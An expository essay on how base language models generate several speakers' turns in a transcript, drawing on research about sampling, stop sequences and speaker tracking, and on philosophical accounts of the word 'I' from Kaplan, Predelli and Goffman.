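# What "I" refers to when a base language model continues a conversation between several speakers

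## What does a base model do with a conversation?

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. If it is given the first half of a news story, it continues the story. In an interview, a play script or a forum thread, it continues as whichever speaker comes next. Speakers say "I", so the text the model adds also contains "I", often referring to several people on the same page.

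"I" is an indexical, a word whose reference depends on the context in which it is used. In the philosopher David Kaplan's theory, it refers to the agent of the context, who is normally the person speaking. This is harder to apply to an interview written by a base model, because the text presents a character as speaking, but a computation produces the words and the character may not exist. What "I" refers to there depends partly on how indexicals work and partly on what the computation does. We start with the computation because it is easier to describe.

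Most people have only used post-trained models, which are base models that developers have trained further, usually to act as an assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses "base model" only for the model before this further training. At that stage, developers have trained the model only to predict how a document continues, using a huge collection of books, news articles, code and web discussions.

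### Tokens and the sampling loop

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or emojis. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a language model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Given the text so far, tokens w₁ to wₙ, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

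Training pushes those probabilities towards what writers wrote. At each position in a document, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was 0.5, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. So the model keeps its total penalty low by spreading probability over the plausible next words in roughly the proportions in which people use them.

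To turn the model's list of probabilities into text, a program outside the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A base model writes entirely by repeating this process, which Shanahan and colleagues call autoregressive sampling.

The person running the program can adjust how random the draw is, usually with a setting called temperature. Twilio's *The Ultimate Guide to OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model* (2020), a tutorial for one of the first widely used base models, explains that at zero the same input always gives the same output, while higher values allow less probable tokens to be chosen. In one of its demonstrations, the model was explaining what a book is, and the draw picked "written" although "pages" had a higher probability. The rest of the explanation then had to continue from "written".

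The loop processes tokens a person typed in the same way as tokens the model generated earlier. The model's parameters don't change during the run, so any continuity in the conversation must come from the growing text.

### The beekeeping interview

A transcript is a text divided into turns that each belong to a speaker, and the names with colons that begin the turns are its speaker labels. For example, part of a radio interview about beekeeping might read "HOST: Ana, when did you start? ANA: I bought my first hive in 1994. HOST: And you, Ben? BEN:" with nothing after the last label.

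The model now generates "I have never owned a hive" one token at a time. The probabilities below are made up, but the procedure is real.

| Text so far ends in | Token drawn | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BEN: | I | 0.40 |
| BEN: I | have | 0.10 |
| BEN: I have | never | 0.25 |
| BEN: I have never | owned | 0.10 |
| BEN: I have never owned | a | 0.60 |
| BEN: I have never owned a | hive | 0.50 |
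| BEN: I have never owned a hive | . | 0.70 |

Multiplying the probabilities in the column gives the probability of the whole sentence, about 1 in 4,800. It is this small because the total probability is divided among the many things Ben could say. On another run, the third draw might be "kept" instead of "never", which would make Ben a beekeeper.

The model samples "I" as the first token here, before anything in the text has established whether Ben owns bees. "I" is likely because the host has just asked Ben a personal question, and people tend to answer those with "I". The speaker label also matters, and there is evidence that models internally track which speaker is which.

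After the full stop, the program keeps drawing tokens in the same way, probably a line break and then the start of a new label. The label is likely to be HOST: because the host has spoken before each guest so far. The model might then write "Never? Then why are you here?" for the host and "I invited Ben." for Ana. The text now contains three uses of "I". A person typed Ana's first "I". The model produced Ben's "I" and Ana's second by the same procedure, within a few seconds of each other.

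The interview can continue like this for pages. If the model's training texts had end-of-document markers, it may eventually produce one. The marker is a token like any other, and sampling ends there only because the program running the model is written to stop at it. Otherwise, the program stops at a length limit, often mid-sentence. The default limit in the 2020 GPT-3 interface was 64 tokens.

In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested how closely base models and their post-trained versions match what people would have said. They used five collections of dialogue, including Reddit threads and logs of people talking to chatbots. The base models were given only the conversation so far, in its natural format, while the post-trained models also needed an instruction: "You are simulating a user in the following dialogue."

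The researchers then compared the probability each model assigned to real human turns with the probability it assigned to its own. For base models the two figures were close, as expected if both sets of turns come from roughly the same distribution. Post-trained models assigned very high probability to their own turns and much lower probability to the human ones. Some of the base models' turns didn't belong in the conversation, and over long stretches their turns could stop fitting what a speaker was trying to do. Still, a base model is the better tool for producing a plausible next line for Ben.

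### One process, every speaker

No speaker in the beekeeping interview is obviously the model itself, and the same is true in systems where one of the speakers is supposed to be a machine.

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, built a system that could look things up before answering. They started with Chinchilla, a base model from DeepMind, and prompted it with a hand-written sample dialogue. The participants in the transcript were User, Agent, Search Query and Search Result. Search results came from Google, and the model could write turns for any of the other three participants. To get a turn, the program added the participant's name to the end of the text and sampled from the model. In one of the rating exercises, a model wrote both the User and Agent turns, and people picked the best candidate for each.

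In one version, the program also used the model's ordinary text prediction to choose the next speaker. It compared the probabilities of the labels "Search Query" and "Agent" and picked the more probable one.

Tanzer, Ahdritz and Melas-Kyriazi (2024), in *Modeling Real-Time Interactive Conversations as Timed Diarized Transcripts*, put this into the mathematics. They treat a conversation as a series of events, each with a time t, a speaker s and a message m. Given everything earlier, the probability of the next event splits into three factors:

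P(t, s, m | earlier events) = P(t | earlier events) × P(s | earlier events, t) × P(m | earlier events, t, s)

In words, the model predicts when someone will next speak, then who, then what they say. One of their training sets was nine years of instant messages between Tanzer and Ahdritz, nearly 1.4 million of them. These were base models with extra training on chat logs, but the extra training gave neither man a special status. The model could continue as either. (The two even let a simulated conversation between themselves decide whose name would go first on the paper.)

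To let a live person take part, Tanzer and colleagues pick one speaker to stand for the user. If the model predicts that this speaker talks next, the program discards the prediction and samples again. The model still predicts turns for both men. The programmers choose, outside the model, which man counts as "the user" and therefore which turns appear on screen as "the model's".

### Why early chat programs needed stop sequences

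A base model left running will write both sides of a conversation. The first chat programs built on base models had to deal with this, because they needed the model to write one side and leave the other to a person.

The usual remedy was a stop sequence, a string that ends generation when it appears in the output. According to OpenAI, the returned text omits the string, so the user never sees it. The obvious choice is the user's speaker label. In Twilio's tutorial, the transcript opens with a made-up greeting between "Human:" and "AI:". Each time the person types something, the program adds it to the transcript, followed by "AI:", and samples until the model produces a line break or a new "Human:" label.

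Ross, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study in Engineering a Conversational Programming Assistant's Persona*, did the same with Codex, a version of GPT-3 further trained on code. Their transcript introduced a programming expert called Socrates and gave a few sample exchanges with a user. They set a stop sequence because the model would otherwise go on to write "the user's anticipated reply".

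In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) prompted their model with 14 fictional conversations to get helpful answers, and used the string "Human:" as the stop sequence. They describe the model as producing this string to indicate that its response is complete. The program does use the string that way, but "Human:" also begins the human's next turn, and if sampling had not stopped there, the model would have gone on to write that turn.

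In the OpenAI forum thread *Limit chatbot response to one line*, a developer described a chat with a Japanese friend, with turns labelled "You:" and "AI:". The model kept writing several further exchanges, including the developer's lines. Someone suggested using "You:" as a stop sequence, which worked, but then the model sometimes added words to the end of the developer's own message before starting an "AI:" turn. This probably happened because the program had not put "AI:" at the end of the text. Without that label, the transcript stops in the middle of the user's line, and more of that line is a plausible continuation.

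The surrounding program adds a label before each answer and cuts the text off after it, which is partly why users seem to be talking to one party who answers and then waits.

### Three candidates for the referent of "I"

In Ben's line "I have never owned a hive," one candidate for the referent of "I" is the character, Ben. The sentence is then about a guest on a radio programme, and it is true if, in the interview, Ben has never owned a hive.

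"I" may also refer to no one. Perhaps nobody has said anything here, and the word only has the form of a referring expression. The sentence would then make no claim about Ben or anyone else.

The last is the generator, meaning the model or the running computation that produces the continuation. If "I" refers to the generator, the sentence is trivially true, because no language model has ever owned a hive.

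Shanahan and colleagues set out the simulator view, in which a base model with its sampling loop simulates characters but is not itself any of them. Marks and colleagues similarly compare the model to an author who has to work out the psychology of everyone in the story.

The predictor view comes from *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023), which argues that training teaches a model to predict what a writer will put next, a different and harder task than being that writer. On this view, Ben's line is a prediction of how a document like this one would continue.

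## How does the model keep the speakers apart?

Without its time factor, the formula from Tanzer and colleagues splits each turn into a choice of speaker and a choice of words:

P(speaker, message | history) = P(speaker | history) × P(message | speaker, history)

This is the chain rule of probability, so it holds for any model. It suits transcripts because the label comes before the message, and the sampling loop draws from the two factors in that order.

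### Ben's turn in two factors

The host has just asked "And you, Ben?" Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the model gives the label "BEN:" a probability of 0.90, "ANA:" 0.06 (she might cut in) and "HOST:" 0.04. With Ben's label in place, "I have never owned a hive." had a probability of about 1 in 4,800. The label and sentence together therefore have a probability of 0.90 × 1/4,800, or about 1 in 5,300. In our example a person typed "BEN:", so the model generated only the words after it.

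The model keeps the speakers apart mostly through the second factor. If the text ended in "ANA:" instead, the same sentence should be close to impossible, with a probability of, say, 1 in 10 million, because Ana has said that she bought a hive in 1994. A model that ignored labels would give the sentence the same probability after either label, so it would have Ana deny owning a hive as often as Ben does.

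We can also use the formula to infer who said a line, such as "I have never owned a hive", when its label is missing. By Bayes' rule, each speaker's probability is the product of that speaker's two factors, divided by the total for all speakers. If the host would say the sentence once in 100,000 turns, the probability that Ben said it is about 99.8%. If the turn were just "Thank you", the words would do little to identify the speaker.

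*Voices as Handles* (2026) removed the speaker labels from 120 dialogues, kept the breaks between turns, and asked GPT-5.6-terra, a post-trained model, how many people were taking part. The model gave the exact number in about 34% of dialogues and came within one of it in 72%. This suggests that a transcript without labels leaves much about its speakers uncertain, although counting people is a different task from attributing lines to them.

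### How attention finds the right speaker

Every word of Ben's turn has to depend on a label that may be hundreds of tokens back, and on what Ben said in earlier turns. Attention is the part of the network that makes this possible.

For each token, the network holds lists of numbers called activations, which it updates layer by layer. In an attention step, the current position computes a query vector q, and every token j up to that point has a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. The weight on token j is

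aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors. The position then adds up the values in proportion to their weights, so it takes in most from the tokens whose keys match its query. Each layer does this many times in parallel with different queries. When the model is about to choose the word after "I have never", one of these attention heads might put most of its weight on "BEN:" and another on the host's question. Nobody programs these matches. Training produces them because they improve the predictions.

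For Ana's second turn, the network also needs some way to connect the token "1994" to Ana, because the token doesn't contain her name. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) proposed that models give a person and that person's attributes a shared marker, a "binding ID". When the researchers swapped the internal activations of two attributes, the model still matched each attribute to its original owner, so it wasn't simply looking up whatever was at a certain position in the text.

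*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) later explained the retrieval step. When a model reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", it can store information about a person and the food they love together on one token. Attention can then use either one to find the other.

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, tested which tokens a model draws on when a text describes several people. They gave Qwen3-32B, a post-trained model, descriptions of eight characters in a row. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a trait from the model's activations. On the tokens about a given character, the probes could recover that character's trait and the previous character's. The model encoded the two in largely separate directions, which Bogdan and Lindsey call the current-entity and prior-entity slots.

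They then tested which activations the model used to answer. They gave it a list like "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", asked for the name of the tall person, and replaced some of the activations with ones from a version in which somebody else was tall. The answer changed when they replaced the activations on the tall person's own tokens, but not when they replaced those on the next person's tokens, although a probe could read the tall person's trait there too. If transcripts work the same way, the model gets Ana's history with bees from her own earlier words, even if the activations on the turns after hers also contain some information about it.

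### The guest who said it was the thief

Earlier models were bad at keeping speakers apart. In *Am I Me or You?*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2022) studied BlenderBot, a 2.7-billion-parameter model pretrained on 1.5 billion examples of dialogue. They fine-tuned it on LIGHT, a collection of about 8,500 conversations from a fantasy role-playing game. The model received both characters' names, a description of its own character, and the setting.

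In one example the model had to play a guest in a barn who meets a thief. The thief says he means no harm, and the model's guest replies: "I am not your friend, I am your thief!" At the point of the mistake, the model gave "thief" a probability of 0.39 and "guest" 0.23. In another, a kitchen helper talking to a hunter explains that it is "just a poor hunter". (What "I" refers to when a turn contradicts its label like this is a separate problem, which comes up later.)

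To find out how common this was, the researchers had crowdworkers hold 100 conversations with each version of the model and mark every reply that implied the wrong identity.

| | Utterances with mistaken identity | Conversations with at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 1.34% | 5.0% |
| Model with 128 tokens of context | 6.45% | 35.1% |
| Model with 1,024 tokens of context | 7.35% | 38.4% |
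| Model made to re-read the character information | 4.00% | 23.8% |
| Shorter-context model with re-reading and a speaker classifier | 2.23% | 14.7% |

Mistakes were slightly more common with a context long enough to hold everything than with one of 128 tokens, where the description of the character drops out after a few turns. Forgetting the description therefore doesn't seem to explain the mistakes.

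The text usually contained enough information to identify the speaker. Given a line and the four lines before it, a separate classifier picked the right speaker out of 427 characters about 84% of the time. The dialogue model made poor use of this information. In an example mapped by Shuster and colleagues, most of its attention was on words that the context and the reply had in common, and almost none was on the characters' names. Adding an attention step over the names and descriptions helped, and so did using the classifier to choose among candidate replies.

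One failed remedy was to train the dialogue model to identify the speaker as well as write the reply. It learned to name the right character about 87% of the time, yet the crowdworkers found mistaken identity in 10% of its utterances, more than before. So a network can learn to identify the speaker fairly well and still write a line that belongs to someone else.

### How more recent models do

The best evidence on recent base models is about style. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, tested Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, each in a base and a post-trained version. Each model took over one speaker from the sixth turn of existing two-person dialogues, which included NPR radio interviews and film scripts.

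The comparison between turns used four measures: length, use of function words such as pronouns and articles, shared proper nouns, and the share of new words. The length score is 1 − |a − b| / (a + b), where a and b are the turns' lengths in words. Turns of equal length score 1, and turns of 10 and 30 words score 0.5.

People's style resembles their own earlier turns more than the other person's. When Blevins and colleagues compared the sixth turn with each of the five before it, the similarity scores for people therefore rose and fell from one turn to the next. The models' scores followed much the same pattern on most measures, but for proper nouns the models drew too heavily on the turn just before.

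This is what we'd expect if the second factor in the formula depends on the speaker. It's not conclusive, though, because the two speakers strictly alternated, so a model could produce the same pattern by imitating every other turn without keeping track of who is speaking. A conversation between three people who speak in no fixed order would be a better test.

The models also copied the conversation's style too much. In 79% of the combinations of model and dataset, counting both base and post-trained models, the model's turns reused significantly more words from the preceding turn than the human turns did. Base models generally adapted more than their post-trained versions. Blevins and colleagues suspect this comes from training on complete documents, which often have a single author and so a consistent style. If so, a base model's guests may sound more alike than real guests would, even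 when the model keeps the facts about each one separate.

Models also mix up facts about the speakers. In the chat simulations by Tanzer and colleagues, one of the two men sometimes talked about having a sister when only the other had one, and sometimes a speaker seemed to answer himself. The mistake about the sister is a failure of the second factor, since the message doesn't suit the speaker. The self-reply could be a failure of either factor. One of the two men rated the simulated chats for consistency from 0 to 6. The smallest model, with 160 million parameters, got 1.45, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 got 3.90, and the real chats got 5.95. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so current base models probably do better, but none of these studies counts identity mistakes in a large recent base model the way Shuster and colleagues did for BlenderBot.

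There is a closer equivalent for post-trained models. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, had pairs of AI agents negotiate over hotel rooms, cars and supplies, one as customer and the other as seller. Sometimes an agent dropped its role and started talking like its partner. Depending on the model and type of deal, this happened in 5% to 70% of completed conversations, typically after seven or more turns. The models were from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-4o and GPT-5.

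These rates can't be taken as rates for base models. The customers made most of the slips, and Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training data may emphasise the business side of such conversations. A model trained to be helpful might also haggle poorly. A base model has no default helpful role to slip back into, so it may make different kinds of errors.

### Working out whom "I" means

Writing "I" in the right places is a different ability from saying whom an "I" in a text refers to. Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz (2025), in *Un-considering Contextual Information*, tested the second ability on four post-trained models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.

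Their 1,600 multiple-choice questions use the fact that quotation marks in English can change who "I" refers to. When a teacher says "Peter says that I am smart", "I" refers to the teacher, but in "Peter says, 'I am smart'", it refers to Peter. The researchers also varied the background story, which should not affect the answer. Peter was either arrogant, and so likely to praise himself, or kind and supportive, and so likely to praise the teacher.

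Without quotation marks, the four models got "I" right about 99% of the time on average. With quotation marks, GPT-4o and Gemini averaged above 94% and Claude averaged 89%, while DeepSeek V3 reached 78% at best and fell to 17% when the story pointed to the wrong person.

A turn in a transcript works like a direct quotation, with the speaker's label in place of "Ben says". The quoted condition is therefore the relevant one here, and it was the harder one for "I".

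The other indexicals went worse:

- With "you", all four models tended to follow the background story instead of the grammar.
- With an unquoted "here", the story decided almost everything. Accuracy was above 96% with one kind of story and below 2% with the other. Quotation marks helped.
- With "tomorrow", Claude and Gemini always counted from the day of the outer speaker's utterance, even when the word stood inside a quotation from another day. GPT-4o did so 94% of the time and DeepSeek V3 83%.

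So these models had not learned one general rule that quotation moves every indexical into the quoted person's situation. They did best with "I", perhaps because the quoted person's name is right next to it, whereas the place and date are usually elsewhere in the story or missing. The models are two years old, and newer ones may well do better. The test also measures only the models' answers, not how they arrive at them.

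### Present speaker and other speaker

The most direct evidence about the inside of a model comes from Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5, again a post-trained model, represents emotions. Their basic tool is the emotion vector, a direction in the space of the model's activations that is associated with an emotion. To get the vector for "sad", they averaged the activations over many short stories about sad characters and subtracted the average over all 171 emotions in the study.

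In a conversation, several people can have emotions at once. To see how the model separates them, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, with an emotion chosen at random for each, such as an excited human and a melancholy assistant. This let them vary the two emotions independently. They then extracted vectors for each speaker's emotion from each speaker's turns, which gives four kinds of vector:

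| | Human's emotion | Assistant's emotion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activations from the human's turns | present speaker | other speaker |
| Activations from the assistant's turns | other speaker | present speaker |

They compared two vectors u and v using cosine similarity, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal).

The model represented the emotion of whoever was speaking separately from the emotion of whoever was not, and the human and the assistant switched between these two roles at every turn. The vector for the human's emotion during the human's turns was similar to the vector for the assistant's emotion during the assistant's turns. The two "other speaker" vectors also resembled each other, but they were nearly orthogonal to the "present speaker" vectors. If the model had instead encoded the human's emotions in one way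 and the assistant's in another, the vectors for the same character would have been similar across turns.

Sofroniew and colleagues repeated the experiment with "Human" and "Assistant" replaced by generic names, "Person 1" and "Person 2", and found highly similar vectors. They saw the same pattern when they presented the dialogue as a story told by the assistant. They found no significant sign of a representation reserved for the assistant, although they say they can't rule one out.

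Bogdan and Lindsey saw something similar with their slots. When the user and the assistant took turns describing characters, the current-entity and prior-entity slots appeared again, and neither slot stayed with the user or the assistant. Bogdan and Lindsey found no difference even when the user and the assistant described themselves.

Suppose the same holds in the beekeeping interview, and Ben is embarrassed. During his turn, the model represents his embarrassment in the present-speaker direction. When the text reaches "HOST:", that direction represents the host's amusement instead, and Ben's embarrassment moves to the other-speaker direction. The present-speaker direction is similar to the word "I", which also stands for a role that different people fill in turn. How this would work with Ana as a third speaker is less clear, since the emotion experiments had only two speakers. In the slot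 experiments, the model represented the character just before the current one strongly and most earlier ones more weakly.

The switch seems to happen at the label, before the model writes the first word of the turn. In another test, Sofroniew and colleagues used eight user messages that called for a reply in a different emotional tone, such as one from a user excitedly putting all their savings into cryptocurrency. The emotions they read from the model's activations at the full stop ending the user's message correlated only weakly with those at the colon after "Assistant" (0.11). The readings at the colon predicted the tone of the reply better than those at the full stop did (correlations of 0.87 and 0.59).

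The researchers also looked for a lasting record of a character's emotional state, one that stayed active on every token whether or not the emotion mattered at that point. They didn't find a convincing one, though it may exist in a form their method can't detect. They found that when a text mentioned someone again, even just as "her", the representation of that person's emotion reappeared in the later layers. As far as we can tell, nothing in the network represents Ben throughout the conversation, and the model puts together the relevant information about him from the text when his turn comes.

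### Is it the same in base models?

The evidence for base models is indirect, because none of these studies ran the two-speaker experiment on one. Sofroniew and colleagues measured emotion activations at the colon after "Assistant" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its base version, and found them broadly similar, with a correlation of 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for emotionally challenging ones.

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the story-based part of the work on the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B. He had Claude write 205,200 new stories following the original design and extracted vectors for the same 171 emotions. As in Claude, the main axis ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. It accounted for 26.7% of the variation, compared with about 27% in the original, and its correlation with human ratings was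 0.72, compared with 0.81. So a model can represent emotions this way without any training as an assistant. Hollowell didn't test whether base Gemma separates the present speaker's emotions from the other speaker's.

I expect a base model to show the same pattern as Claude, where it was just as clear for "Person 1" and "Person 2" as for the assistant. Base models are trained on many novels, interviews and forum threads, and keeping track of who is speaking helps predict such text. The experiment would not be hard to run, since the weights of several base models are public.

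### Tracking a speaker and referring to one

There is fairly good evidence that language models compute who is speaking and use the result, though imperfectly, to choose the words. This doesn't show that "I" in Ben's turn refers to Ben. A subtitling program that gives each speaker a different colour also keeps track of who is speaking, but we wouldn't examine the program to find out whom "I" refers to in a film.

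The tracking is compatible with all three candidates. If "I" refers to the character, the tracking explains how the model writes Ben consistently. If "I" refers to nothing, the model keeps consistent records about a man who doesn't exist. If "I" refers to the generator, the generator uses the records to produce its sentences, just as a liar uses his memory of a false story to keep telling it consistently.

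The lack of an assistant-specific representation doesn't rule out the generator as the referent of "I" either. The assistant is one more character in the transcript, so the experiments didn't test whether the model represents itself as the thing producing the text. Tests of whether models recognise their own writing bear more directly on that question.

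## Whose "I" is it when someone else produces the words?

People often say or write "I" to refer to someone else. A secretary writes "I am in meetings until three" on a note for an employer's door. An interpreter tells a court "I was at home that night" for a witness. Philosophers of language have argued about similar cases since the 1980s, because some of them seem to conflict with the standard theory of how "I" works.

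### Kaplan's rule for "I"

That theory comes from Kaplan's *Demonstratives* (1977), which separates two kinds of meaning. The character of an indexical is a rule that every competent speaker knows and that stays the same across uses. The content is what the rule yields on a particular occasion. The rule for "I" is that it refers to the agent of the context.

We can write a context as a list, c = (a, t, p, w), of an agent, a time, a place and a possible world. The character of "I" takes c and returns a, just as that of "now" returns t and that of "here" returns p. If Ben is the agent, the content of "I have never owned a hive" is a claim about Ben. If Ana says the same sentence, its character is unchanged, but its content is a false claim about Ana.

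In Kaplan's theory, the rule only determines who "I" refers to and is not part of the content. The claim is about that person, whether or not he is speaking. In an earlier theory, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach took "I" to mean, roughly, "the person who utters this very word". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Demonstratives and Indexicals* points out that this would make "If nobody had uttered this word, I would not exist" a truth of logic, although the speaker could have existed and kept quiet. On Kaplan's theory, if the rule did lead from Ben's "I" to the generator, the sentence would be about the generator itself and would not mean "whatever produced these words has never owned a hive".

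Kaplan calls "I" a pure indexical because the rule that it refers to the speaker is enough to settle the referent. A word like "he" often also needs a gesture, such as pointing. Someone who says "I" refers to himself even if he points at another person, believes he is another person, or intends to refer to somebody else.

The one relevant exception is quotation, as in "Peter says, 'I am smart'". Kaplan explains that a speaker who quotes the word "I" mentions it without using it.

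### The answering machine

Kaplan considers only what he calls proper contexts, in which the agent is at the context's place at the context's time in the context's world. "I am here now" is true in every such context, so nobody who says it can be wrong. It still isn't a necessary truth, since Kaplan gave his paper in Portland and could have been at home in his garden.

It follows that "I am not here now" should always be false. People nevertheless recorded it on their answering machines, and callers took it to be true. Briciu, in *Indexicals and Communicative Affordances*, traces the conflict to three commitments in Kaplan's theory:

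- We find the referent of an indexical by applying its character to the context of utterance.
- "I", "here" and "now" return the agent, place and time of that context.
- The agent is always at that place at that time.

If the recorded message can be true, we must give up at least one of these. Kaplan mentions the case in a footnote, where he says that "now" in such a message refers to the time of playback, but he doesn't discuss it further.

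The "I" in the message is easy to interpret because it refers to the person who recorded it. In *There's No Place Like "Here" and No Time Like "Now"*, Atkin (2006) discusses a variant in which "I" is also a problem. A lecturer sees students waiting outside an absent colleague's office. He takes a note saying "I am not here now", which he wrote the day before for his own door, and sticks it on the colleague's door. The students take "I" to mean the colleague, who neither wrote the note nor put it up.

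### Changing the context or changing the rule

Predelli (1998), in *Utterance, Interpretation and the Logic of Indexicals*, leaves Kaplan's characters unchanged but distinguishes the context in which someone produces words from the context in which those words should be interpreted. According to Atkin, the relevant context is the one the producer intends. The lecturer intends the students to interpret his note as it hangs on the colleague's door, so the agent is the colleague.

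The philosophers Corazza, Fish and Gorvett objected that this makes reference too easy. If the lecturer can refer to his colleague with "I" just because he intends to, he should be able to refer to practically anyone. Bianchi (2013), in *How to do things with recorded words*, answers a parallel objection about what makes a written message an order or a plea by counting only intentions that the writer makes available to the audience. This restriction seems reasonable for "I" too. By sticking the note on the colleague's door, the lecturer shows the students whom he means. A private intention to refer to Napoleon would not count, because the students would have no way to know about it.

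Corazza and his colleagues prefer an account without intentions, in which the social setting determines the agent, the time and the place by convention. For example, "now" refers to the time of playback on an answering machine and usually to the time of writing on a postcard.

Such conventions are hard to state. Bianchi repeats Predelli's example of two notes a lecturer might put on an office door. In "I am on leave today", the word "today" means the day someone reads the note. In "Today the dean is getting on my nerves", it means the day of writing. Briciu makes the same point with a video will. "Today, I met with my lawyer" is about the day of the recording, while "Today, you all received a phone call from my attorney" is about the day the family watches it. The kind of device therefore doesn't determine what "today" refers to. But "I" and "my" refer to the same person throughout each pair,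 so the examples are good evidence against a fixed convention for "today" and give little reason to doubt one for "I".

Michaelson, in *Shifty Characters*, also relies on convention but builds it into the meaning of the words. He adds a fifth item to the context, its type. In a face-to-face context, the agent is the speaker. On a postcard it is the author, and on an answering machine it is the owner of the line. (He admits that "owner" is not quite right, since a company may own the line and the greeting is not about the company, and suggests something like "recognised possessor".) When a recording device is new, people could use "I" and "now" on it in several ways that would work equally well. Once most people have settled on one, everyone else has a reason to follow, because a message that uses the words differently will probably confuse its audience.

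Briciu himself gives up the third commitment, that the agent has to be present. He distinguishes producing words from uttering them. When a traffic officer holds up a stop sign, the officer is telling people to stop, not whoever made the sign. Similarly, the owner of an answering machine produces the words when recording the greeting, but utters them later, each time a caller hears them as planned. This works well for "I am not here now" on an answering machine. It doesn't obviously help with the note on the colleague's door, since the lecturer is the one using the words there.

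### Keeping Kaplan's theory as it is

Other philosophers think the theory can be kept. Ciecierski (2022), in *A Note on the Demonstrative Uses of Indexicals*, argues that "I" in the borrowed note works like "this person" rather than as a pure indexical, so something has to indicate who is meant. On this view, sticking the note to a particular door does that.

Connolly (2017), in *I'm Here Now, But I Won't Be Here When You Get This*, treats answering machine messages as a game of make-believe. Callers pretend the owner is speaking at the other end of the line, and they learn something true through the pretence. On this account, the words keep the literal meaning Kaplan described.

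Åkerman, in *Indexicals and Reference-Shifting*, also looks for an explanation in how hearers work out what a speaker means. One of his examples is a Monopoly player who says, "I know that I am on Baltic Avenue." The first "I" seems to refer to the player and the second to her game piece. The setting is the same for both words, so Michaelson's context types can't explain the change. The speaker's intentions could, but Åkerman prefers to keep them out of the theory of meaning if possible.

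Atkin gives another reason to doubt theories that work by choosing a different context. At a concert, a friend whispers, "Here Mozart gives the line of the refrain to the oboe." The friend uses "here" to refer to a moment in the performance, and no choice of context can make a word for places refer to a time. Predelli or Corazza could set this case aside as an idiom or a demonstrative use. But Atkin argues that they could then say the same of the note on the colleague's door, and would no longer have a reason to change Kaplan's theory.

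Nobody denies that the students understand "I" as the colleague; the dispute is about how they do so. If Åkerman's approach is right, readers could likewise understand Ben's "I" as Ben while the word, strictly speaking, referred to something else. The other accounts allow the word itself to refer to someone who didn't produce it.

### Animator, author and principal

The word "speaker" covers several roles that one person usually fills. The sociologist Erving Goffman separates them in his essay "Footing", in *Forms of Talk* (1981). The animator physically produces the words, the author chooses the sentiments and the wording, and the principal is the person whose position the words state and who has to stand by them.

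*Interactive Footing* (2007) applies this to a conversation in which Ann tells a story about her husband, Don, and repeats a phrase he used. Ann is the animator because she speaks the phrase. Don is its author, and in telling the story Ann holds him accountable for saying it.

Goffman mentions depositions, interpreters and actors as cases where different people do the jobs. He was writing about speech, but his terms also apply to notes and scripts.

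| Case | Animator | Author | Principal | Whom people take "I" to mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana talking about her bees | Ana | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| Secretary's note on an employer's door | Secretary | Secretary | Employer | Employer |
| Audiobook of a ghostwritten memoir | Hired reader | Ghostwriter | Celebrity | Celebrity |
| Interpreter in court | Interpreter | Witness, though the interpreter picks the English words | Witness | Witness |
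| Actor playing Hamlet | Actor | Shakespeare | Nobody outside the play | Hamlet |
| Actor in an advert saying "I lost ten kilos" | Actor | Copywriter | The company | The customer in the advert |

In the audiobook, three people do the three jobs, but listeners easily understand that "I" means the celebrity, who may not have written or read aloud a single sentence. Court interpreters likewise reserve "I" for the witness, calling themselves "the interpreter" when they need to speak for themselves. In *Reframing Footing*, Sidnell connects Goffman's roles with this habit of referring to oneself in the third person, known as illeism.

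"I" does not always refer to the principal, though the table might suggest that it does. The company is responsible for the advert's claim about losing ten kilos, but nobody takes the "I" in that claim to mean the company.

Another of Goffman's terms, "figure", fits better here. A figure is a person in the scene that the words describe, rather than the scene in which someone is speaking. When an old man says "I ran away to sea at fifteen", the "I" is a figure connected to him only by his life story. Quotation can remove even that connection. In "She said, 'I insist you shut the window'", the "I" refers to the woman in the story, who said those words, and not to the person now telling it.

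Ben's line looks most like the Hamlet row. The generator is the animator, and Ben is the figure. The generator is also the author, at least in the limited sense that the words come from its probabilities and the draw, though whether it selects any sentiments is debatable. There is no principal outside the interview, since nobody in the real world has committed to the claim that Ben never owned a hive.

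### The producer rule

The simplest rule is that "I" refers to whoever or whatever produced the words. Åkerman starts from a similar view, in which the agent of the context is the producer of the utterance. Under this rule, the "I" in "I have never owned a hive" refers to the generator.

It also makes Ana's "I" refer to two different things. "I bought my first hive in 1994" would be about the person who typed it, and "I invited Ben" would be about the model that produced it. Both sentences appear under Ana's label in the same interview, so a reader would have no idea that the subject had changed.

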